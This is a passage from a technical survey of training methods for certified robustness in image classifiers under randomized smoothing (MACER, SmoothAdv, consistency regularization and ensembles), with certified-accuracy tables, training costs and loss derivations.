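
| σ | Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 65 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
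| 0.25 | MACER | **68** | **57** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 54 | 49 | 43 | **37** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | MACER | **64** | **53** | 43 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | **27** | **25** | **20** |
| 1.00 | MACER | **48** | **43** | **36** | 30 | 25 | 18 | 14 |

MACER has higher certified accuracy than SmoothAdv at small radii and lower certified accuracy at large radii, except on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, where the two are almost identical. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, MACER's clean accuracy is 16 points higher, but SmoothAdv's certified accuracy at radius 1.75 is 11 points higher. A user who needs large radii would do better with that SmoothAdv network despite its lower ACR.

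Much of this contrast comes from the choice of baseline. The SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.5 used an attack radius of 2, which favors large certified radii over small ones. Jeong and Shin evaluated MACER on the full CIFAR-10 test set and found a lower ACR than first reported, because the original code had used 500 consecutive images. In their results for σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv with an attack radius of 1 is within two points of MACER at every radius, so the two methods can reach nearly the same trade-off between small and large radii.

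MACER sometimes lowered clean accuracy on other datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised the ACR from 0.469 to 0.540 at σ = 0.25, but clean accuracy fell from 90% to 86%. On MNIST at σ = 1, it fell from 95% to 89%.

### Training time

Zhai and colleagues timed the three methods at σ = 0.25 on the same machine, with one NVIDIA P100 graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

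| | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seconds per pass through the data | 31 | 1,990 | 504 |
| CIFAR-10, number of passes | 150 | 150 | 440 |
| CIFAR-10, total hours | 1.3 | 82.9 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet, seconds per pass through the data | 2,155 | 7,724 | 3,537 |
| ImageNet, number of passes | 90 | 90 | 120 |
| ImageNet, total hours | 53.9 | 193.1 | 117.9 |

On CIFAR-10, one pass of MACER takes 16 times as long as one pass of Gaussian training, which matches its 16 noisy copies per image. A pass of SmoothAdv takes four times as long as one of MACER because it also runs a ten-step attack on eight copies. MACER loses much of this advantage by training for nearly three times as many passes as SmoothAdv. When Zhai and colleagues stopped MACER after 150 passes, it took 21 hours and reached an ACR of 0.531 at σ = 0.25, just below SmoothAdv's 0.538. At σ = 0.5, its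 ACR was 0.712, just above SmoothAdv's 0.709. On ImageNet, MACER used only two copies per image, so a pass took less than twice as long as one of Gaussian training.

Whether SmoothAdv or MACER trains faster depends on how many steps SmoothAdv's attack takes. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) compared MACER with SmoothAdv using a two-step attack on eight copies. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv took 15.5 hours and MACER took 32.8. On ImageNet, with a one-step attack, SmoothAdv took 48 hours and MACER took 70. The two-step attack still gave SmoothAdv an ACR of 0.541 on CIFAR-10, so the ten-step attack in the original timing was probably longer than necessary.

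Jeong and Shin got the opposite order on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where training took 14.1 hours with MACER and 23.1 with SmoothAdv. But MACER needed 9.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.0 for SmoothAdv, probably because computing the gradient of an average over 16 copies requires keeping the intermediate results for all of them at once. Avoiding attacks saves computation on each pass, but whether it shortens training overall depends on the number of copies, passes and attack steps.

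### The average certified radius as a score

Zhai and colleagues added the ACR because crossing curves like these give no clear ranking. Sun and colleagues date its first use in evaluation to 2020.

To see why the ACR equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, take one image with certified radius R. Its own curve has height 1 up to R and height 0 beyond, so the area under it is R. The certified-accuracy curve is the average of these curves over all test images, and its area is the average of their areas:

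ACR = ∫₀^∞ (certified accuracy at r) dr

For MACER on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, joining the tabulated values with straight lines and ending the curve at the sampling limit of 1.9 gives an area of about 0.725, close to the reported ACR of 0.726.

By the same calculation, MACER's curve covers about 0.09 more area than SmoothAdv's up to radius 1.0 and about 0.08 less beyond it. MACER's final lead is only 0.017 because these two differences nearly cancel.

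ACR is also close to what MACER optimizes. With γ = 8, the hinge stays positive up to a radius of 4σ, so the robustness term is λ(4σ − R_soft) for nearly every correct image. Lowering this term raises the average radius. Strong ACR results are therefore a good sign that the training worked as intended, but they are not independent evidence that the classifier is more useful.

### Variations on the radius loss

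Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, removed the noisy copies. Their method calculates approximately how Gaussian noise on the input changes the mean and spread of the values in each successive layer. If the difference between the two highest class scores is roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, then p_A is Φ(μ/s). Putting this into the certificate cancels Φ⁻¹:

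R = σμ/s

The loss then contains no Φ⁻¹. Training ran five times as fast as MACER on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as fast on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, the ACR on CIFAR-10 was 0.543, far below MACER's 0.726. On ImageNet it was 0.560, slightly above the 0.553 of a MACER network in the same comparison. The CIFAR-10 gap may partly reflect network depth, since Zhen and colleagues used 18 layers and the MACER scores they list match those originally reported for 110 layers. Their approximation also gets worse with depth. By layer 17 of an ImageNet network, the estimated spread was about 70% larger than the spread measured by sampling.

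Liu and colleagues combined SmoothAdv and MACER in a method called AdvMacer. It finds an adversarial example with SmoothAdv's attack and then applies the MACER loss at that point, so the network learns to have a large certified radius there as well as classify it correctly. AdvMacer takes as long to train as SmoothAdv. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, its ACR was higher than SmoothAdv's by 0.013 at σ = 0.25, 0.007 at σ = 0.5 and 0.036 at σ = 1. On ImageNet, the gains were between 0.018 and 0.036. The attack and the radius term therefore seem to help in somewhat different ways, although most of these margins are small for 500 test images.

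*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) also uses the hinge outside image classification, in reinforcement learning. There, a smoothed policy chooses an action, and the radius is the distance within which perturbing the observation cannot change that choice. The paper uses MACER rather than SmoothAdv because the hinge needs only one extra forward pass per batch, while SmoothAdv's attack would roughly double the computation for training.

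## Rewarding the same answer under different noise (2019–2020)

SmoothAdv and MACER are meant to raise p_A by increasing the average softmax value of the true class. A simpler approach is to penalize any difference between the network's outputs on different versions of one image during training.

### Stability training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, added such a penalty to smoothing. They derived a certificate that gives larger radii than that of Lecuyer and colleagues, though smaller ones than the later theorem of Cohen and colleagues. To raise the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images, they borrowed stability training from earlier work on image noise. For an image x with label y, the loss is

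−log F_y(x) − λ Σ_k F_k(x) log F_k(x + δ)

Here F_k is the softmax value of class k, δ is Gaussian noise, and λ is a weight. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the cross-entropy between the clean output and the noisy output, which is small when the clean output is confident and the noisy output is close to it. The label appears only in the first term, so the network learns to classify noisy copies by matching its own output on the clean image.

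On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 65.6% of images at a radius of about 0.14, with 80.5% clean accuracy. The best earlier certified defense they list, a sequence of several networks, certified 58.7% with 68.8% clean accuracy. They also plot clearly worse results without stability training, and conclude that stability training generally works better than Gaussian training. But they don't say whether the network in that comparison was trained with any noise. If it wasn't, the plot shows only that some form of noise training is needed.

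Jeong and Shin later compared stability training with Gaussian training directly and found no such advantage on CIFAR-10. Stability training had a slightly lower ACR at all three noise levels, and its clean accuracy was about four to five points lower. On MNIST its ACR was slightly higher. They attribute the CIFAR-10 results to the added difficulty of requiring the network to do well on the clean image as well as the noisy ones. Smoothing almost never evaluates the network near the clean image, so meeting this extra requirement does little to improve the certificate.

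*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also uses stability training as a certified defense, with a slightly different measure of the gap between the clean and noisy outputs. The term for this gap does not contain the label y, so the paper can apply it to unlabeled images.

### Why agreement is sufficient

Jeong and Shin's own method, consistency regularization, leaves out the clean image and compares noisy copies with each other. They split the error as MACER does, into wrong answers and right answers with a radius R below the target r. They leave the first kind of error to an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy and bound the second:

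1{g(x) = y and R < r} ≤ 1{R < r} = 1{P(f(x + δ) = g(x)) < Φ(r/σ)}

On the right, R is the radius for the class g returns, whether or not that class is correct. The inequality holds because dropping the condition g(x) = y can only add cases. The equality comes from solving the certificate formula for the vote share.

If the network gives identical outputs on all noisy copies, the winning class gets every vote. The right-hand side is then zero for every r, so the second kind of error disappears.

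Agreement between noisy copies is far from necessary for certification. At σ = 0.5, a vote share of 84.1% is enough to certify a radius of r = 0.5, and the softmax values can vary a great deal between copies that all get the same label. But agreement is a practical training target because it can be measured on a few copies without treating the average softmax value as an estimate of the vote share.

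### The loss

For each image, training draws m noise vectors δ₁, …, δ_m and minimizes

(1/m) Σᵢ [ℒ(F(x + δᵢ), y) + λ · KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + δᵢ))] + η · H(F̂(x))

F̂(x) is the mean of the m softmax outputs. The symbol η, which stood for noise in SmoothAdv's formulas, is a weight here.

- ℒ is the cross-entropy of each noisy copy against the true label, the same loss as in Gaussian training.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_k P_k log(P_k/Q_k). It measures how far each copy's output is from the mean output, and is zero only when the two are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly training enforces agreement.
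- H is the entropy, H(P) = −Σ_k P_k log P_k. It is highest when all classes have equal softmax values and zero when one class has everything. The penalty discourages the network from reaching agreement by being equally unsure about every copy.

When λ = η, the last two terms combine into λ times the average cross-entropy between the mean output and the individual outputs. Jeong and Shin usually kept η at 0.5 and used λ to control the trade-off between accuracy and radius. Their main experiments on top of Gaussian training used λ values from 5 to 20.

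The method needs at least two copies, because with one, the mean equals the single output and the KL term is always zero. Using more than two helped only slightly on MNIST at σ = 1, where raising m from 2 to 4 and then 8 increased the ACR from 1.740 to 1.756 and 1.762.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes and m = 2. The table gives the loss for three pairs of noisy copies, with λ = 10 and η = 0.5.

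| | Agree on the true class | Differ | Agree on the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax values of the true class | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| Average KL | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Total loss | 0.66 | 2.99 | 1.51 |

In the middle column, the mean output is 0.7 for the true class and 0.3 for the other. The KL divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.05) = 0.32 for the first copy and 0.13 for the second, for an average of 0.23.

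The first two pairs have the same mean, so any loss that depends only on the average softmax value is the same for both. Their losses under Gaussian training differ by only 0.07. The KL term adds 2.26 to the loss of the second pair, in which the classifier assigns one copy to the wrong class.

More than two thirds of that penalty comes from the confident copy, so the network can reduce it by lowering its confidence on easy copies as well as by raising it on doubtful ones. This fits Jeong and Shin's results from running trained networks on 10,000 noisy copies of one MNIST image. Consistency regularization gave a smaller gap between the true class and its closest rival than the other methods did, but the gap varied less from copy to copy. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that robustness depends on the distance to the decision boundary in the input space, which is not the same as this gap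 in the outputs.

Another reviewer asked about the step from vote shares to the differentiable loss, which can be lower even when the votes agree less. Two noisy copies with true-class values of 0.95 and 0.55 are both classified correctly but have an average KL of 0.155. Copies with values of 0.52 and 0.48 split their votes, yet their KL is below 0.001. The sufficient condition justifies the loss at its minimum, where all outputs are identical, but doesn't guarantee that every reduction in the loss raises p_A, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

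### Results on CIFAR-10

Jeong and Shin evaluated each method on the full test set. The SmoothAdv rows marked "best" use the strongest network they selected from those Salman and colleagues released. The last five columns give certified accuracy in percent, and the radius 0 column gives clean accuracy.

| σ | Training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.424 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 |
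| 0.25 | Stability | 0.421 | 72.3 | 43.3 | 27.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv, best | 0.544 | 73.4 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 0.531 | 79.5 | 55.8 | 40.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.552 | 75.8 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.50 | Stability | 0.521 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 32.5 | 23.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv, ε = 1 | 0.689 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 40.6 | 33.6 | 21.8 |
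| 0.50 | SmoothAdv, best | 0.717 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 0.691 | 64.2 | 49.9 | 42.3 | 34.8 | 20.2 |
| 0.50 | Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.720 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 36.2 | 22.8 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 0.542 | 47.2 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| 1.00 | Stability | 0.526 | 43.5 | 32.8 | 27.0 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv, best | 0.785 | 45.6 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 30.9 | 24.1 |
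| 1.00 | MACER | 0.744 | 41.4 | 35.2 | 32.3 | 29.3 | 23.4 |
| 1.00 | Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.756 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 34.3 | 30.0 | 22.9 |

Compared with Gaussian training, consistency regularization raises the ACR by 30% to 39% and lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Some of the gain could come from the second noisy copy of each image, which the Gaussian baseline lacks. The extra copy probably contributes little at σ = 0.5, since Zhai and colleagues obtained only a tenth of MACER's gain when they used 16 copies without the radius term.

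The fairest comparison with the other methods is at σ = 0.5, where MACER, SmoothAdv with an attack radius of 1, and consistency regularization all have about 64% clean accuracy. Consistency regularization matches or exceeds the certified accuracy of the other two at every radius reported, usually by one to three points. The best SmoothAdv network has nearly the same ACR as consistency regularization, but its clean accuracy is 11 points lower and its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is 6 points higher. At σ = 1, SmoothAdv has the higher ACR.

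A reviewer objected that MACER was better on clean images and at small radii. In the published results, this is true only at σ = 0.25.

The same λ of 10 also raised the ACR on two other architectures at σ = 0.5, from 0.524 to 0.686 on a 20-layer residual network and from 0.494 to 0.661 on DenseNet-40. SmoothAdv with an attack radius of 1 scored slightly higher on both, at 0.692 and 0.671.

### ImageNet, MNIST and training time

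On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, consistency regularization with λ = 5 raised the ACR from 0.733 to 0.822, slightly below SmoothAdv's 0.825. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 37% to 44%, while clean accuracy fell from 57% to 55%. At σ = 1, the ACR rose from 0.875 to 0.982, but SmoothAdv reached 1.040. Jeong and Shin present these results as coming from a single fixed setting, although they lowered η from 0.5 to 0.1 at σ = 1.

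On MNIST at σ = 1, consistency regularization had an ACR of 1.740, compared with 1.620 for Gaussian training, 1.570 for MACER and 1.779 for SmoothAdv. Jeong and Shin repeated the MNIST experiments with five random starting points, and the standard deviation of the method's ACR was below 0.002. They report only single runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the method's lead of 0.003 over the best SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.5 is little evidence of a real improvement.

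The method's advantage in computation is clearer. Training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 took 8.7 hours on one graphics card, nearly twice the 4.6 hours of Gaussian training but 38% less than MACER and 62% less than SmoothAdv. It needed no more memory than Gaussian training, because it runs no attack and uses only two copies. The SmoothAdv run used a ten-step attack, and a shorter one would narrow the gap.

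### Agreement on the wrong class

The bound behind the method doesn't depend on whether g is right, and neither do the KL and entropy terms. A network that labels every noisy copy of a cat "dog" still satisfies the sufficient condition. Only the cross-entropy with the true label penalizes this error.

In the worked example, that is enough to correct the prediction for a single image. If both copies move together from 0.3 toward 0.4, the total loss falls from 1.51 to 1.25 and the KL stays at zero. But the pair that agrees on the wrong class already has a much lower loss than the pair that differs. With these numbers, this holds whenever λ is above about 3.5. If noise hides the distinguishing detail on some copies of an image, the network can lower its loss by changing its correct predictions on the other copies to the wrong class. Larger values of λ should therefore raise certified accuracy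 at large radii and lower clean accuracy.

The MNIST experiments at σ = 1 show this trade-off, followed by a sudden collapse. The last four columns give certified accuracy in percent.

| λ | ACR | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.619 | 96.3 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.714 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.740 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 41.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.735 | 94.1 | 78.5 | 42.4 | 5.9 |
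| 20 | 1.720 | 93.0 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 1.226 | 73.2 | 53.9 | 27.4 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 0.846 | 44.9 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 0.456 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 9.8 |

Clean accuracy falls by about three points as λ rises to 20, then by another 20 points between λ = 20 and λ = 25. At λ = 50, the classifier's accuracy is close to chance, but most of the images it classifies correctly have very large certified radii.

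An earlier version of Jeong and Shin's paper gave the KL and entropy terms equal weight. With that weight set to 40, the MNIST network scored 11.3% at every radius up to 2.5. About the same share of the test images are 1s, the most common digit, so the network had evidently learned to answer "1" for every input. Its ACR of 0.432 is what such a network would get if every image of a 1 received the largest radius that sampling can certify.

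Stability training fails in the same way at much lower weights. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 10% at every certifiable radius once λ reached 5, while consistency regularization still worked at λ = 10 and 20. Consistency regularization therefore tolerates a wider range of weights, as Jeong and Shin claim. They suggest that ending in a constant classifier is even desirable for a term that trades accuracy for robustness. Because the drop is abrupt, practitioners have reason to check clean accuracy after every increase in λ.

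The entropy term does not seem to prevent the collapse. Jeong and Shin added it because penalizing disagreement alone often pushed predictions too close to uniform when λ was large. On MNIST at σ = 1, however, the KL term alone reached an ACR of 1.707 with 93.4% clean accuracy at λ = 50, where the full loss had collapsed. At λ = 5, the entropy term helped slightly, raising the ACR from 1.729 to 1.740.

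On CIFAR-10, the drop in clean accuracy also depends on how strongly training rewards consistency. The earlier version of the loss, with a weight of 20 on both terms, reached an ACR of 0.737 at σ = 0.5, but clean accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.0%. The published setting has an ACR 0.017 lower and clean accuracy 5.3 points higher. The small drops in the CIFAR-10 table may understate the increase in wrong answers, because more consistent votes should mean fewer abstentions and, as with SmoothAdv, some of those abstentions may have become confident mistakes.

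### Adding the penalty to SmoothAdv

Another training loss can replace the cross-entropy in the first term. Jeong and Shin combined the penalty with SmoothAdv, comparing the network's outputs on noisy copies of the attacked image. They used λ = 1 or 2 on CIFAR-10.

The ACR rose from 0.544 to 0.548 at σ = 0.25, from 0.717 to 0.726 at σ = 0.5, and from 0.785 to 0.816 at σ = 1, the highest ACR in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments. But clean accuracy at σ = 1 fell from 45.6% to 41.7%, and certified accuracy was lower at every reported radius up to 1.0. The whole gain came from larger radii, such as 2.25, where certified accuracy rose from 14.9% to 17.3%. The penalty therefore shifted an already robust network's accuracy further toward large radii, which helps only users who need certification at those radii.

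Jeong and Shin propose extending the penalty to other noise distributions, such as Laplace noise, which gives certificates for perturbations measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) applies consistency to a network's internal representations instead of its class outputs.

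## Ensembles as base classifiers (2020–2022)

The training methods described so far change the loss of a single network. An ensemble combines several trained networks by averaging their outputs. The smoothing theorem applies to the ensemble as it does to any other base classifier. During certification, every network runs on each noisy copy of the image, and the class with the highest average score gets that copy's vote.

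### The margin under noise

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) attribute the benefit of ensembles to lower variance. For an image and two classes, the margin z is the network's pre-softmax score for the class that wins the vote minus its score for the other class. The margin varies across noisy copies of the image, and the winning class gets a copy's vote whenever z is positive. If z is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, p_A is Φ(μ/s) and the radius is σμ/s, the formula that Zhen and colleagues put into a training loss. An ensemble enlarges the radius by reducing s after training.

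Let k now stand for the number of networks. Suppose each margin has mean μ and variance s², and any two margins have correlation ζ. The average margin still has mean μ. Its variance is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

Var = [k·s² + k(k − 1)·ζs²] / k² = s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

For example, let μ = 1, s = 1, σ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.5. One network has a p_A of Φ(1) = 0.841 and a radius of 0.50. With five networks, the variance falls to (1 + 0.5 × 4)/5 = 0.6 and the standard deviation to 0.77, so p_A rises to Φ(1/0.77) = 0.902 and the radius to 0.65.

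| Networks | Variance of the margin | p_A | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.876 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.902 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.911 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.919 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.921 | 0.71 |

The gain levels off because the variance ratio for k networks is ζ + (1 − ζ)/k. Averaging cannot reduce the first term, which is variation that all the networks share. Averaging five networks already removes 80% of the second term. The radius cannot grow by more than a factor of 1/√ζ, however many networks are used.

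Horváth and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't assume a normal distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, p_A is at least 1 minus the sum, over the other classes, of the margin's variance divided by its squared mean. Lower variance therefore raises this bound. The bound is loose. With five networks in the example, it is only 0.4, while the actual p_A is 0.90.

Averaging helps only if the networks are right on average. If the true class's margin has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the class gets 31% of the votes from one network and 26% from an ensemble of five, so the ensemble gives the wrong answer more consistently than its members do.

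### Variation from noise and variation from training

Networks trained from different random starting points also differ in their scores on the clean image. Horváth and colleagues therefore split each score into a part from the clean image and a part caused by the noise. Using fifty 20-layer networks with Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, they estimated that the correlation between networks was about 0 for the clean part and 0.82 for the noise part. Noise therefore shifts the networks' scores in much the same way, even though their errors on the clean image are unrelated.

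With these estimates and 1,000 noisy copies, their model predicts that 50 networks would raise the expected radius of the image they studied by 191%. Running a single network on 50 times as many copies would raise it by only 28%.

The 191% figure needs careful interpretation because the calculation treats both the clean scores and the noise part as random. A certificate applies to networks that are already trained, so their clean scores are fixed. Those scores affect the mean margin, but only the noise part makes votes differ between noisy copies of an image. With a correlation of 0.82, averaging the noise part can raise μ/s by at most 10%. The rest of the predicted gain comes from replacing one network's mean margin, which may be unusually low for that image, with a typical one.

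Over the CIFAR-10 test images, the ACR of these networks rose from 0.434 for one network to 0.517 for 50, a gain of 19%. The 10% limit is only a rough guide, because the correlation of 0.82 may not be typical of other images and the two-class calculation leaves out the other eight classes. The formula does predict the leveling off well. Three networks gave 63% of the gain from 50, five gave 80% and ten gave 92%, compared with predicted shares of the variance reduction of 68%, 82% and 92%.

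### How much plain averaging gains

Horváth and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seeds and weighted them equally in the ensemble. The table shows the ACR of one 110-layer network and of an ensemble of ten on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one network | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Gaussian, ten networks | 0.541 | 0.648 | 0.607 |
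| Consistency, one network | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.778 |
| Consistency, ten networks | 0.583 | 0.756 | 0.809 |
| SmoothAdv, one network | 0.527 | 0.707 | 0.844 |
| SmoothAdv, ten networks | 0.560 | 0.730 | 0.855 |

They summarize their results as an ACR gain of 5% to 21% over the strongest member for ensembles of 3 to 10 networks, with record ACRs of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. The 21% gain comes from Gaussian training at σ = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 record comes from the SmoothAdv ensemble at σ = 1, which improved on its strongest member by only 1.3%, so most of that record is due to SmoothAdv. The ImageNet record is better evidence for ensembles, because combining three networks trained with consistency regularization raised the ACR at σ = 1 by 8%, from 1.022 to 1.108.

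Ensembling improves networks trained with consistency regularization or SmoothAdv less than it improves Gaussian-trained networks. This fits the variance explanation, since both methods already make a network's outputs vary less under noise, leaving less variance for averaging to remove. Averaging also does not replace better training. At σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten Gaussian-trained networks has a lower ACR than a single network trained with consistency regularization, although the ensemble's clean accuracy is six points higher.

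Averaging often improves accuracy at both small and large radii, unlike most changes to the loss. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, it raised clean accuracy from 65.8% to 69.0% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.0% to 29.8%. With SmoothAdv at the same noise level, clean accuracy barely changed.

An ensemble performs worse when its members differ widely in quality. On ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues averaged three SmoothAdv networks that Salman and colleagues had trained with different attack radii. The ACR rose from 1.011 to 1.065, but clean accuracy was 38.6%, two points below the best member's. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, combining one SmoothAdv network with one consistency-regularized network gave an ACR of 0.572. Adding a MACER network lowered it to 0.567.

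### The cost of running several networks

A plain ensemble runs all k networks on every noisy copy, whereas some other architectures route each input to only one of several networks. Training and certifying the ensemble therefore take k times as long as for a single network. On one graphics card, Horváth and colleagues needed 3.3 hours to train a single CIFAR-10 network with consistency regularization and 4.1 hours to certify 500 images with it. At that rate, training ten networks takes about 33 hours and certifying the same number of images with them takes about 41.

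They reduce the certification time with two shortcuts. The first is adaptive sampling, which requires the user to fix a target radius r in advance. Certification then only has to decide whether p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), and often a small sample is enough:

1. Choose the likely class as usual, then run the base classifier on 100 fresh noisy copies.
2. If the lower confidence bound on p_A is high enough for radius r, certify the image.
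3. If an upper confidence bound shows that certification is very unlikely to succeed, abstain.
4. Otherwise, repeat with 1,000 fresh copies, then 10,000, then 120,000. If the last stage does not settle the question, abstain.

A false certificate could arise at any of the four stages, so each stage gets a quarter of the allowed failure probability. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000 to make up for this stricter limit.

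Certifying a radius of r = 0.25 at σ = 0.25 requires p_A to be at least 0.841. If all 100 copies in the first stage get the same class, the lower bound is 0.92, and the image is certified with 0.1% of the usual sample. At r = 0.75 with the same σ, p_A must be at least 0.9987. Since 1,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 0.992, the first two stages can only reject images at this radius.

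The second shortcut, K-consensus, first runs only the K most accurate networks on a noisy copy. If they all return the same class, the others do not run. This rule defines a slightly different base classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies to it as well.

The table shows the savings for ten consistency-regularized networks with K = 5, compared with standard certification of the same ensemble.

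| Target radius | σ | Reduction in noisy copies | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 55 times | 67 times |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 18 times | 25 times |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 6 times | 10 times |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 15 times | 24 times |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 8 times | 15 times |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 6 times | 12 times |

All the speedups are at least tenfold, so certifying ten networks this way takes no longer than certifying one by the standard procedure. But adaptive sampling also speeds up certification of a single network, by about 35 times at r = 0.25 and 5 times at r = 0.75. When the ensemble and the single network each use the shortcuts available to them, the ensemble still takes about five times as long. Adaptive sampling returns only a yes or no for the target radius, so it cannot produce the individual radii that the ACR averages. Neither shortcut reduces training time.

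A fair test gives a single network the same computation as the ensemble by running it on more noisy copies of the input. At σ = 0.5, Horváth and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten networks on 100,000 copies with one network on a million.

| Training | One network, 100,000 copies | One network, 1,000,000 copies | Ten networks, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
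| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |

For Gaussian training, the ensemble has a much higher ACR. For consistency regularization, the extra copies produce almost the whole gain by raising the maximum radius that sampling can certify, which enlarges the radii of easy images. Although the ACRs are then nearly equal, the ensemble still certifies more images at every radius up to 1.75, usually by one to four percentage points. At radius 2.0, the single network certifies 14.6% of images and the ensemble certifies none.

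An ensemble of small networks can achieve a higher ACR than one large network while using fewer parameters. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, three 20-layer networks reached an ACR of 0.486, compared with 0.450 for the 110-layer network, and together had 47% as many parameters.

### Learned weights

An earlier design, SWEEN (smoothed weighted ensembling), gives each network its own weight. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) train the networks, freeze them, and then choose nonnegative weights that sum to one by minimizing the cross-entropy of the weighted average on noisy images. Choosing the weights for three networks took 1.5 minutes.

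SWEEN reached an ACR of 0.680 on CIFAR-10 with six residual networks of 20 to 110 layers, trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.574 for the best member. An ensemble of three small networks trained with MACER reached 0.727, about the same as the 0.726 that Zhai and colleagues reported for one 110-layer network. Training the three took 33.9 hours, versus 49.4 for one 110-layer network.

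Liu and colleagues argue that ensembles help because they combine the strengths of different networks and can give poor ones little weight. They prove that with enough randomly drawn networks, some choice of weights comes arbitrarily close to the best ACR of any mixture in a broad class. A convex loss makes the weights easy to find. The theorem gives no estimate of how much six networks should gain.

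Their analysis uses the fact that smoothing and averaging can happen in either order:

E[Σ w_j F_j(x + ε)] = Σ w_j E[F_j(x + ε)]

Here F_j is the softmax output of network j, w_j is its weight and ε is the noise. The identity holds for the soft smoothed classifier but not for vote counts, so the ensemble's average softmax value for the true class cannot exceed that of its best member on the same image, although its p_A can.

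Suppose three networks classify three noisy copies of an input into two classes. On each copy, a different network gives the true class a softmax value of 0.3, while the other two give it 0.7. Each network averages 0.57 over the copies and classifies two of them correctly. The ensemble also averages 0.57, but it has that value on every copy, so the share of correct votes rises from two thirds to one. This gain comes from variance reduction, not from exchanging the order of smoothing and averaging.

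The experiments also suggest that learned weights contribute little. Horváth and colleagues tried them on ten networks at σ = 0.25 and got a slightly lower ACR than with equal weights, 0.538 against 0.541 for Gaussian training and 0.579 against 0.583 for consistency regularization. Learned weights are probably more useful when some members are much weaker than others. The networks don't need different architectures either. Liu and colleagues combined eight 110-layer networks that differed only in their random seeds, and the ensemble reached an ACR of 0.691 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.581 for its best member.

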